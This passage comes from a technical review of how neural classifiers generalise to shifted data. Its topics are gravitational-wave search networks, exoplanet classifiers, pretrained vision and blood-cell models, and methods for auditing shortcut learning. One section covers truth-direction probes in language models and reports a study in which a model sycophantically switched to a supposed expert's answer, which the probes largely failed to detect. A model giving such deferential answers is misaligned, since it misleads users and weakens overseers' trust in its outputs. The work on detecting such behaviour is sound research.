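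Nagarajan and Messenger acknowledge a mild overlap between training and test data but argue that Sage-Broad did better because it trained on a wider range of spectra, not because of the overlap. As evidence, they added one simulated signal to half of 500,000 noise samples. Sage-Broad scored the signal higher than Sage-Limited did, even in noise from the training period, where the test month's spectra should have given it no particular advantage. The two versions scored pure noise from the test month similarly.

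This experiment shows how the networks handle typical noise, but the difference between them comes from very rare noise. At ten false alarms a month, they found almost the same number of signals, 4,731 and 4,760. At one false alarm a month, Sage-Broad found 470 fewer signals and Sage-Limited found 1,425 fewer. Only about ten noise events in a month of data separate these two thresholds, so Sage-Limited must have given very high scores to a handful of them. A sample of 250,000 noise windows is far too small to show whether the test month's spectra helped Sage-Broad with such events. A better control would be to recolour the training noise with an equally wide range of spectra from a period that is in neither the training nor the test data. The study proposes generating artificial spectra, which would serve the same purpose, but did not test this.

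A threshold that depends on the highest-scoring noise event in one month is also imprecise. If a search raises one false alarm in a month, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about one in 40 months to 5.6 a month. Three training runs of Sage-Broad with different random seeds showed how much the result varies between runs, but all three used the same month of noise.

Sage also benefited from the test data in other ways. Nagarajan and Messenger report that they tuned the whole method using prior knowledge of the test set, including the range of masses and the length of the signals. PyCBC's templates covered the same range of masses, but its ranking of candidates, unlike Sage-Broad's training, was not tuned to the test's uniform distribution of masses. They expect that such tuning would help PyCBC find more heavy mergers. From the five versions of each network with the lowest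 validation loss, they also kept the one that found the most signals in the test set at one false alarm a month. Choosing on the test set makes the reported result somewhat too high.

The attempt to treat light and heavy black holes more equally was less successful. Sage-Annealed found 13% fewer signals than PyCBC, and Sage-D4 Metric found 40% fewer. But when the team trained and tested a network with the same distribution of masses on simulated Gaussian noise, it did about as well as PyCBC at every chirp mass. The training distribution therefore worked in principle, but real noise was much harder to reject. Most of the loss again came at the strictest threshold. At ten false alarms a month, Sage-D4 Metric was only 4% behind PyCBC.

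### Removing parts of Sage

Nagarajan and Messenger ran an ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They first reduced the variety of the training data by using a fixed set of a million signals, a million noise samples from about three weeks, and no recolouring. Sage then found far fewer signals, and adjusting the training settings to the smaller dataset recovered only part of the loss.

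They also kept the large training set but replaced Sage with a ResNet-50, a standard network about the size of the one AresGW uses. The ResNet-50 also found far fewer signals. A deeper ResNet-152, with slightly more parameters than Sage, did a little worse than the ResNet-50, although a larger network might have needed longer training. Removing the estimates of merger time and chirp mass from the ResNet-50 reduced its detections further. Both the variety of the data and the design of the network therefore seem to matter.

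In the last ablation, the team replaced only the network that compares the two detectors, and the number of detections fell drastically. They had found that some designs give the same score to every signal above a certain strength. If one glitch in a month scores close to that shared score, the threshold for one false alarm a month rises to about the same level, and the search can lose a large share of its signals at once. A network with this fault could still do very well on a balanced test, where one misclassified glitch hardly changes the accuracy.

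The same sensitivity to single glitches makes the ablations less precise than they appear. They compare networks at a false-alarm rate of one a month, using a single month of noise, so one or two glitches may account for part of the difference between two networks. The study presents the results as histograms without total counts. It also infers that AresGW would not improve much with Sage's training data from tests of a similar standard network, not AresGW.

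Sage rejected glitches about as well as PyCBC in the test month, which contained 16,531 glitches at Hanford and 28,739 at Livingston. Glitch types that were rare in training did not seem harder to reject than common ones, though Nagarajan and Messenger caution that one month is too short to be sure. For a new observing run, they propose measuring some of its noise spectra, recolouring the old noise to match, and training the network on it for one or two more rounds.

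### What did the 2026 studies change?

Several studies from 2026 report that a gravitational-wave network works on new kinds of data. Their results are hard to compare because each study changed something different between training and testing.

Verma, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network–Guided Parameter-Space Constraints for Gravitational-Wave Searches from Binary Black Holes*, tested a network on signals that differed from its training signals only in how the masses and spins were drawn. The training signals came from a matched-filter template bank, which has more templates where a small change in mass or spin alters the signal most. The test signals were drawn uniformly over the same range of masses and spins. The network separated signals from noise with more than 99.8% accuracy, so training on the template bank was enough to cover the range.

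This is a change in signal density within a familiar range. The black holes had masses between 5 and 50 solar masses in both sets, the sky position and distance were fixed, and the team rescaled the signals to SNRs between 10 and 20. The noise had the spectrum of LIGO's design sensitivity, which the detectors have not yet reached. Even an accuracy this high isn't enough for a search. If a network mistook only 0.1% of noise windows for signals, a search that moved in steps of 0.1 seconds would produce about 26,000 false alarms a month.

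Mobilia and colleagues tested their method on signals with physical effects missing from the template bank. The method filters the data with 5,448 templates for pairs of equal, non-spinning objects and stacks the results into an image, which a small network classifies as signal or noise. They randomly shifted the merger time in each image by up to 0.2 seconds so that the network could not rely on a fixed position.

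PyCBC-style consistency checks gave lower scores to real signals when the merging objects were spinning, because a spinning merger doesn't quite fit a non-spinning template. The network was not affected in this way and performed about as well as the matched-filter search. However, its training data included spinning signals, so the experiment shows that the network can compensate for a limited template bank, not that it can detect an effect absent from its training data.

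All the noise in these experiments was simulated, and 30% of the samples contained artificial glitches. Without glitches, the network was worse than matched filtering and found 20% of the signals from merging neutron stars at a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000. With four-second windows end to end, that is about 65 false alarms a month.

In *Deep Learning Detection of Beyond-General-Relativity Deviations in Gravitational-Wave Signals*, Shahzad (2026) trained a network to distinguish ordinary merger signals from ones with altered amplitude, phase or frequency. Shahzad states that the network generalises to types of alteration absent from training, but describes the "unseen" test set as containing a range of alteration strengths left out of training, which is a smaller change than a new type.

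The unseen set also contains only altered signals, so accuracy on it does not measure false positives. A program that called every signal "altered" would score 100%. This may be why the network sometimes did better on the unseen set than on the ordinary test set, with 84.6% against 75.5% in one experiment with simulated noise. In another experiment, all the noise came from a single 32-second recording around the first detected merger. Excluding the merger, the recording contains only about six non-overlapping four-second samples, so the training and test examples must have shared much of their noise.

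Heisenberg and Hemmatyar (2026), in *Identifiability Limits of Gravitational Wave Phase Deviations*, tested the change from simulated to recorded noise more directly. Their networks classified each signal as ordinary general relativity or one of six kinds of deviation from it. They trained some networks on Gaussian noise and others on noise recorded at Hanford in the first part of LIGO's third observing run. They then tested each group on Gaussian noise and on recordings from the second part of the run, using sources that were not in the training set.

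| Training noise | Accuracy in Gaussian noise | Accuracy in recorded noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Recorded | 21.7% | 21.0% |

Training on recorded noise made almost no difference. These accuracies are low, since guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, but the task is hard because many deviations are weak and the different kinds look alike. A reference classifier given the exact form of each deviation reached only 22.6% on the same sources in Gaussian noise. The networks had little accuracy to lose, but the result was similar for strong deviations, where networks trained on Gaussian noise fell from 31.3% to 29.2% when tested on recorded noise.

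The recorded noise was also cleaner than the data a search must handle. Heisenberg and Hemmatyar left out periods that LIGO had flagged for poor quality and stretches with excess power, which would remove many loud glitches. They also assumed the masses and spins of each source were known. They set the threshold for a deviation so that about 1% of ordinary signals would exceed it, whereas Sage can accept only one noise window in 26 million. A network can therefore perform well on average when the noise changes from Gaussian to recorded, and still fail as a search because of a few glitches.

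### From Kepler to TESS

When planet classifiers trained on Kepler data are used on TESS data, the instrument changes, the records are shorter and the starlight is more blended. WATSON-Net, a neural network trained on Kepler signals, had a recall of 0.903 on Kepler at the threshold where its precision was 0.99. On TESS, its precision was 0.93 and its recall 0.76.

These figures don't give the exact loss, because they come from different thresholds. Raising a threshold normally increases precision and lowers recall, so a fair comparison would hold one of them constant. Both were lower on TESS, so the different thresholds alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Precision also depends on the share of planets in each test set. The precision figures correspond to about one false alarm per 99 planets found on Kepler and 7.5 per 100 on TESS. That difference could come entirely from the test sets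 if the ratio of planets to non-planets was about 7.5 times higher in the Kepler test, but this would not explain a fall in recall.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on labels from the new telescope as well. Valizadegan and colleagues did this with ExoMiner++, which they trained on both Kepler and TESS signals. Its TESS results therefore show how useful Kepler data are as additional training material, not how a classifier trained only on Kepler would perform. In 2026, ExoMiner++ 2.0 extended the method to a different type of data from the same telescope, TESS's full-frame images, which cover many more stars but record each one less often.

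Another planet-finding program, EXOVEIL, recovered all 47 known planets it was tested on. The 95% confidence interval for its recall is 92.5% to 100%, but the test did not measure false positives.

Real/bogus classifiers can be adapted to another telescope with a few hundred labelled examples from the new camera, far fewer than developers normally collect to train one from scratch. But a classifier that made no mistakes on 300 bogus detections could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, with as many bogus detections per real object as in the KMTNet data, at most about 40% of the detections it classified as real would be real.

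### Tests that are still missing

The networks performed well on new combinations of familiar masses and spins, and on recorded noise after the researchers had removed its worst parts. Sage-Limited also worked on a different month of the same observing run at ten false alarms a month, but did worse than PyCBC at one a month. None of these results shows that a network would still work after a major detector upgrade without retraining. To test this, researchers could train a search on LIGO's third observing run, fix its threshold and apply it unchanged to the fourth. They would need several months of data to check a rate as low as one false alarm a month.

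New kinds of glitch need a separate test. Researchers could remove one whole class of glitch from the training noise, as in a grouped split, and then count the false alarms that class causes. For new kinds of signal, Mobilia and colleagues could train a network only on non-spinning mergers and test it on spinning ones. For planets, researchers would need to test a Kepler-trained classifier on TESS data without changing its threshold, and count the planets it misses separately from the false signals it accepts.

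## Does pretraining on very large datasets change the answer?

Sage and the KMTNet networks learned only from examples of their own task. Many developers now start from a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a larger and more general dataset. They can then fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the new task. They can also leave it frozen and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that an internal layer produces for each input.

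A third option is to use the model zero-shot, without training it on the new task. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned images to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a text that belong together. To sort pictures into cats and dogs, a developer writes a short description of each class and assigns each picture to the class whose description matches it best.

### Which inputs are still new?

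Pretraining makes it hard to establish that test data are unlike the training data. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness to artificial changes, consists of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar corruptions. These corruptions were new to a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of images and texts from the web, and easily found pictures with the same corruptions. A network pretrained on such a collection may therefore do well on ImageNet-C either because it can handle unfamiliar kinds of images or because it saw similar corruptions in training.

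When developers don't disclose the pretraining data, nobody can search them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use perplexity as an indirect measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token uᵢ. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. On models whose training text is public, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that text.

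A shift can matter even if it does not raise perplexity. Translating statements into French or Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, but it made true statements much harder to distinguish from false ones using the model's activations.

### What happened to the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested pretrained networks. They still used "in-distribution" (ID) to mean data from the same source as the task's own training examples, although the networks had also learned from other data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the task were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, on both held-out and new data. For CIFAR-10 and satellite images, both groups followed the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on new data. For camera-trap photographs, the pretrained networks followed a separate line, which also seemed to depend on the strength of regularization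 during fine-tuning.

Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help more with photographs from unfamiliar camera traps than with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. The theorem behind the line assumes that the classifier is independent of the direction of the shift. Pretraining data can contain information about that direction, so the effect of pretraining can differ between shifts without contradicting the theorem.

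ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10, so the team could test ImageNet networks zero-shot, without training them on CIFAR-10, by restricting their answers to the ten classes. The results formed a separate line from the ordinary one, closer to equal accuracy on the original test set and a rebuilt one. Neither test set's source had influenced these networks, so part of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself. The zero-shot networks were still less accurate on the rebuilt set, which suggests that its pictures are also harder for them.

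### Where CLIP's robustness might come from

On many older OOD test sets, CLIP models do much better than networks trained only on ImageNet. But in the CIFAR-10 comparison, Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models and found them only slightly above the ordinary line and below the line of the zero-shot ImageNet networks. ImageNet is far smaller than CLIP's training set, so more pretraining data does not necessarily increase effective robustness (accuracy above what the line predicts). Taori and colleagues had also found that a model trained on 300 million images was slightly below their line.

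The diversity of the pretraining data may matter more than its size. In the earlier two-feature model, the second feature predicts the label in the training data but is reversed in the new data. Suppose the pretraining data comes from many sources and the second feature is reversed in half of the examples. A classifier that uses both features equally is then right about 71% of the time, while one that ignores the second feature is right 84% of the time. Training on diverse data can therefore favor a classifier that ignores the shortcut. The camera-trap result fits this explanation, although Miller and colleagues did not test it by varying the diversity of the pretraining data.

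Another possibility is that web-scale data contain pictures very similar to the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They ranked LAION images by similarity to a test set, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, then removed some and trained CLIP models on the rest. Removing the most similar images reduced accuracy more than removing dissimilar or random ones. Which images were removed also mattered more for CLIP than for a small network trained on ImageNet.

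Similar training images therefore contribute to CLIP's accuracy. This comparison alone doesn't show whether they account for its whole advantage, or whether similarity in style or in content matters more. The web images most similar to a drawing of a dog are probably other drawings of dogs, so removing them removes examples of both drawings and dogs.

### Gaining accuracy and losing robustness

Fine-tuning can bring back a shortcut that diverse pretraining had discouraged. Suppose pretraining has produced a classifier that uses only the reliable first feature, with weights (1, 0). A developer then fine-tunes it on data from a single source, where the second feature also predicts the label. As the second weight grows from 0 to 0.5, held-out accuracy rises from 84.1% to 91.0%, while accuracy on new data falls from 84.1% to 67.3%. At a weight of 1, held-out accuracy peaks, but accuracy on new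 data is no better than chance.

A developer who watched only held-out accuracy would see steady improvement. Training only a linear probe carries the same risk, because the probe's weights also come from the task's examples. Miller and colleagues trained probes on CLIP's activations and found that they were generally closer to the ordinary line than zero-shot models were.

They also describe a parallel study of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which found that models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. Accuracy on new data didn't necessarily fall. For example, the line with slope 0.7 from the earlier calculation predicts 72.2% accuracy on new data for a model with 80% held-out accuracy. If a zero-shot model with that held-out accuracy gets 78% on new data, its effective robustness is 5.8 points. If fine-tuning then raises the two accuracies to 95% and 89%, effective robustness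 falls to 1.5 points, even though the model is more accurate on both kinds of data.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C as a test for models pretrained on web data. They applied six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories. One model they tested was a large vision transformer pretrained with CLIP's method on about two billion web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly.

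| Distortion | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of other images pasted on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of small, similarly coloured pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Picture redrawn as bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Shifted segments and colours, as in a digital glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of lighter and darker cells | 88.2% | 97.8% |

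To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify, the team fine-tuned the model on more than 336,000 distorted training images (last column). Accuracy rose sharply for five distortions and by almost ten points for the checkerboard, where it was already high. So most of the errors were not inevitable, although the fine-tuned model may have learned cues that people would not use.

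Nine models pretrained on the same web collection differed much more on LAION-C than on older OOD tests. The standard deviation of their accuracies was about 27 points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 points on the older tests. Models that did well on the older tests could therefore have large differences that those tests didn't reveal.

Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current models, and set the highest strengths so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance. The low accuracies therefore don't measure how web-pretrained models handle new pictures in general. The evidence that the distortions are new to the models is partly indirect. Li and colleagues cite lower accuracy, which could come from difficulty alone, and a larger statistical distance from LAION, which they measured with a CLIP network's own features.

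The results also do not show that pretraining has failed to help. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best models matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three.

### Blood cells from another laboratory

Medical images provide a less artificial test. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) compared 15 pretrained networks at sorting white blood cells into five types. They froze each network, trained a linear probe on 70% of a collection of 10,298 cell images, and tested the probe on the remaining 30% and on three collections from other sources that used different equipment and preparation.

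The table shows five of the results as F1 scores averaged over the cell types. The last row is for a small network trained from scratch on the same cells.

| Network | Pretraining images | Held-out | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
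| Phikon | Tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 pretrained networks scored at least 0.98 on held-out cells, but only between 0.248 and 0.704 on the new collections. DinoBloom-L, the best on held-out cells, was tenth on MLL23 and first on Matek. Differences between such high held-out scores are too small to guide the choice of network, since a gap of 0.002 is about six of the roughly 3,090 test images.

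Pretraining helped on MLL23 and Raabin, where every pretrained network beat the one trained from scratch. But on Matek, the network trained from scratch did better than ten of the 15 pretrained ones. The held-out scores may be slightly too high, because the collections lacked consistent patient identifiers and the team had to split them by image.

The probes' confidence also became unreliable on new data. Sharma and Tapadiva measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's size. The error was 0.004 on held-out cells but averaged 0.35, or about 35 percentage points, over all networks and new collections. On MLL23, the probes' confidence was too high.

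A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Fitting the constant on held-out cells reduced the error only to 0.32, because the probe was already well calibrated on those cells. Fitting it on labelled cells from the new collection reduced the error to 0.07.

Sharma and Tapadiva also tried to correct the shift without labels. The main change they could measure was in each feature's average value, so they rescaled the new images' features to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This helped when the cell types were equally common. In realistic blood samples, most white cells are neutrophils, so the average mainly describes neutrophils, and rescaling by it lowered the F1 score by 0.07 to 0.08. Averaging each predicted cell type separately and weighting the types equally worked better, raising the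 mean score in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, by 0.059 on average. The calibration error fell only to 0.29.

DinoBloom's pretraining had included all three collections that were new to the probe, but not the one that supplied the held-out cells. Sharma and Tapadiva had to match an anonymous collection in DinoBloom's documentation to MLL23 to establish this. Including a laboratory's images in pretraining did not prevent a large drop in performance on that laboratory's images, but the study cannot show how much it helped.

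### Probes for true and false statements

Researchers train similar probes on language models, hoping to flag false statements. A probe's weights define a truth direction if true statements score higher than false ones. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions transfer between datasets, and later studies have tested how far they transfer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on 478 others. In a 32-layer model, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on held-out statements. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

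The early activations mostly carried a feature that indicates truth in ordinary statements and falsehood in negated ones. At layer 7, this feature accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with 10% for a feature that indicates truth in both. Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal this reversal because none of the held-out statements were negated.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the wording of the statements. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probes were 7% accurate on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate on a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish-English translation, where the wording classifier was at chance. The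 same method can therefore transfer almost perfectly to one dataset and fail on another that looks closer to its training data.

A probe can also fail on harder versions of its task. Poulis and colleagues trained one on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some of the information, but the first probe had not learned to use it.

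A new dataset usually differs from the training data in topic, style and difficulty at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate these changes. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical notes. They trained probes on four language models using textbook-style versions of 400 questions and tested the probes on the other 100.

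The mean held-out AUC was 0.775. It fell by 0.095 when only the style changed. In a separate comparison, it fell by 0.031 on medical specialties absent from training. On other exam collections, it fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another, where the probes were only a little better than chance. Rewriting questions from the harder collection in the format of the original exam barely changed the AUC (0.559 instead of 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how that exam's wrong answers were written, but they did not test this directly.

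The loss from style may be larger than 0.095, because the team chose the best layer for each style using that style's test results. Other ways of choosing the layer gave losses between 0.080 and 0.160.

How well a probe works also depends on where the falsehood appears in a text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when more conversation followed it. Ending every conversation with a request to consider whether it contained a lie helped considerably. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving all the inputs the same ending.

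The most worrying failures for lie detection involve a change in why a model produces a falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and ethics. The probes had AUCs above 0.95 on held-out statements and transferred well from one kind to another. To test them on sycophancy, the team asked a model science questions twice, the second time with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. The probes could hardly detect when the model switched to the expert's answer (AUC about 0.55).

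A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. The poor transfer therefore showed only that training on one kind of statement had not found a common truth direction, not that the model lacked one. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on seven separate datasets mostly transferred badly and pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but this result alone doesn't rule out a shared direction either.

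Ying and colleagues predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity between two probes, measured in a way that amounts to correlating their scores on the new data. But this method, like estimating the line, requires labelled examples from the new source, because the second probe is trained on them.

Retraining on the new kind of data does not solve every problem. When Haller and colleagues trained fresh probes on each altered version of their statements, negation had no effect, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes and not from the language model. But typos, odd punctuation and unusual word order still made true and false statements harder to separate.

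## How can one find out what a trained classifier has learned?

A probe can show that a network's activations contain some piece of information, such as which hospital an X-ray came from. Held-out accuracy can't show whether the classifier uses that information, or whether the information will still predict the label on inputs unlike the training data, and an auditor needs to know both.

### Which parts of the input matter?

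The simplest method is occlusion. An auditor covers one part of an input, runs the classifier again and records how much its score changes. Repeating this for every part maps which ones affect the score. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) applied this to networks that divide an image into small patches called tokens, removing one token at a time. Kang found that the training method substantially affected how much networks relied on spurious features, even when they had the same architecture.

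Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals, but such methods take hundreds of runs per image, according to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026). They can also miss information that appears twice. If an X-ray has a hospital marker in two corners, covering one may not change the score because the network can still use the other. A grey square over part of a picture is also unfamiliar to the network, so the score may change because of the square rather than what it covers.

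Saliency maps use the gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's score S changes when a pixel changes slightly. The method takes the network and one input, and returns a number for each pixel, usually drawn as a heatmap. However, the gradient can be near zero for an important pixel if the score has already levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path to the input x from a baseline x̄, such as a black image:

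attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline.

A linear score with weights (0.2, 1) has the same gradient everywhere, so with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the attributions are 0.2 and 1. A classifier with weights (1, 0.2) would have attributions of 1 and 0.2. These classifiers have the same held-out accuracy in the earlier two-feature model, so attributions can distinguish them when the held-out test can't. But the attributions don't show that the second feature reverses in the new data. An auditor still needs to know how the data arise to recognise that feature as a shortcut.

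The choice of baseline can also hide a feature. With a baseline of (0, 1), the second feature's attribution would be zero, whatever its weight. This could matter for the KMTNet networks that rejected asteroids because there was no galaxy nearby. If empty sky has pixel values near zero, a baseline of zero gives it almost no attribution.

A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. A network that recognises real sources by shape and one that recognises them by brightness would both have heatmaps centred on the source. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most heatmap analyses for examining one image at a time and assuming that people can see the shortcut. It proposes a quantitative audit that combines the heatmaps of a whole dataset.

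### Which strategies recur?

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a pretrained deep network that they fine-tuned on the collection, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older image-classification method. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as horses.

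The team made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's output and passes it back through the network. It divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5.

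For a photograph of a horse, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not lower test accuracy.

The team then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

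SpRAy starts with the heatmaps h₁, …, hₙ of all the images in a class and measures the similarity of each pair, for example by

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close two heatmaps must be to count as similar. It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to summarise each heatmap in a few numbers, and clusters the results. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the horse photographs fell into four groups. In one group the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it responded to the source tag, once in upright photographs and once in wide ones.

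SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

SpRAy outputs a set of groups, and a person still has to judge which of them reflect a shortcut. It can also miss small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. It performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few examples broke the link between shortcut and label. Those few examples are the most useful to an auditor because they show what the classifier does when the shortcut and the label disagree.

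### Which concepts does the network represent, and which does it use?

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can look for it in the network's activations. To build a concept vector, the auditor collects inputs with and without the feature, records the activations a of one layer, and trains a linear probe to separate the two sets. The probe's weights form a vector v, which points in the direction that distinguishes them. The sensitivity of the class score f to the concept is

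∇f(a) · v,

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v.

An accurate probe shows that the layer represents a feature, but not that the classifier uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations, where the first measures the shape of a source and the second is 1 if there is a galaxy nearby and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the final score equals the first activation. A probe with v = (0, 1) detects nearby galaxies perfectly. But the gradient of the score is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to v is zero, and changing the second activation has no effect on the answer.

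The probe may also have learned the wrong concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept vectors often have high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept. If most images with a galaxy show supernovae and most images without one show artefacts, a "galaxy" probe may have learned to detect supernovae. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend taking the examples with and without the concept from the same class.

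To check whether a network uses a concept, an auditor can remove it from the activations. If v has length 1, this means replacing a with

a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v,

where z is the average activation of examples without the feature. If many answers change, the network was probably using that direction. However, Delzer and Bender warn that the projection can also damage legitimate features that are not roughly perpendicular to v.

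Sparse autoencoders look for features without a list of suspects. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector of activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in detecting hazards on building sites, uses the version

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

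where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that ĥ is as close to h as possible. The study's dictionary had four times as many entries as the layer had activations, and at most 32 were active at a time.

A person interprets an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *BlueGlass* (2025) did this with the top 64 inputs for each entry in an object detector, and found one entry for hands that seemed to encode a spurious correlation.

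*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that among thousands of entries, some will match any label by chance. If 4,000 entries had nothing to do with the label, a test at the 5% level would still select about 200 of them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when autoencoders were trained on artificial data in which two features were correlated, the entry for one also contained part of the other. A shortcut is correlated with the intended feature in the training data, so autoencoders may be least reliable for the features that an auditor most wants to separate.

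*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the intended one. An auditor who examines only one layer may therefore miss part of the problem.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the search. It maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer, then flags concepts that the network uses for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. The method still requires someone to decide which data count as unbiased.

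### Which inputs fail, and which training examples caused it?

Sorting a classifier's errors by the right property can reveal a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using training examples that contain a suspected cue but lack the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier assigns that label to these examples more often than to examples without the cue, it may be relying on the cue.

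In a telescope search, the cue could be a nearby galaxy and the label "real". Suppose a network calls 60 of 200 artefacts near galaxies real, but only 20 of 200 elsewhere. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2/200), or 0.04, so a difference of 0.2 is very unlikely to be chance. But the difference may arise because artefacts near galaxies are harder to recognise. *UNMASK* therefore uses this kind of comparison only to choose which cues to test further by editing the texts.

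The comparison is impossible if the cue and the label always occur together, as in the COVID-19 X-ray datasets. The auditor then has to find or create examples in which one occurs without the other.

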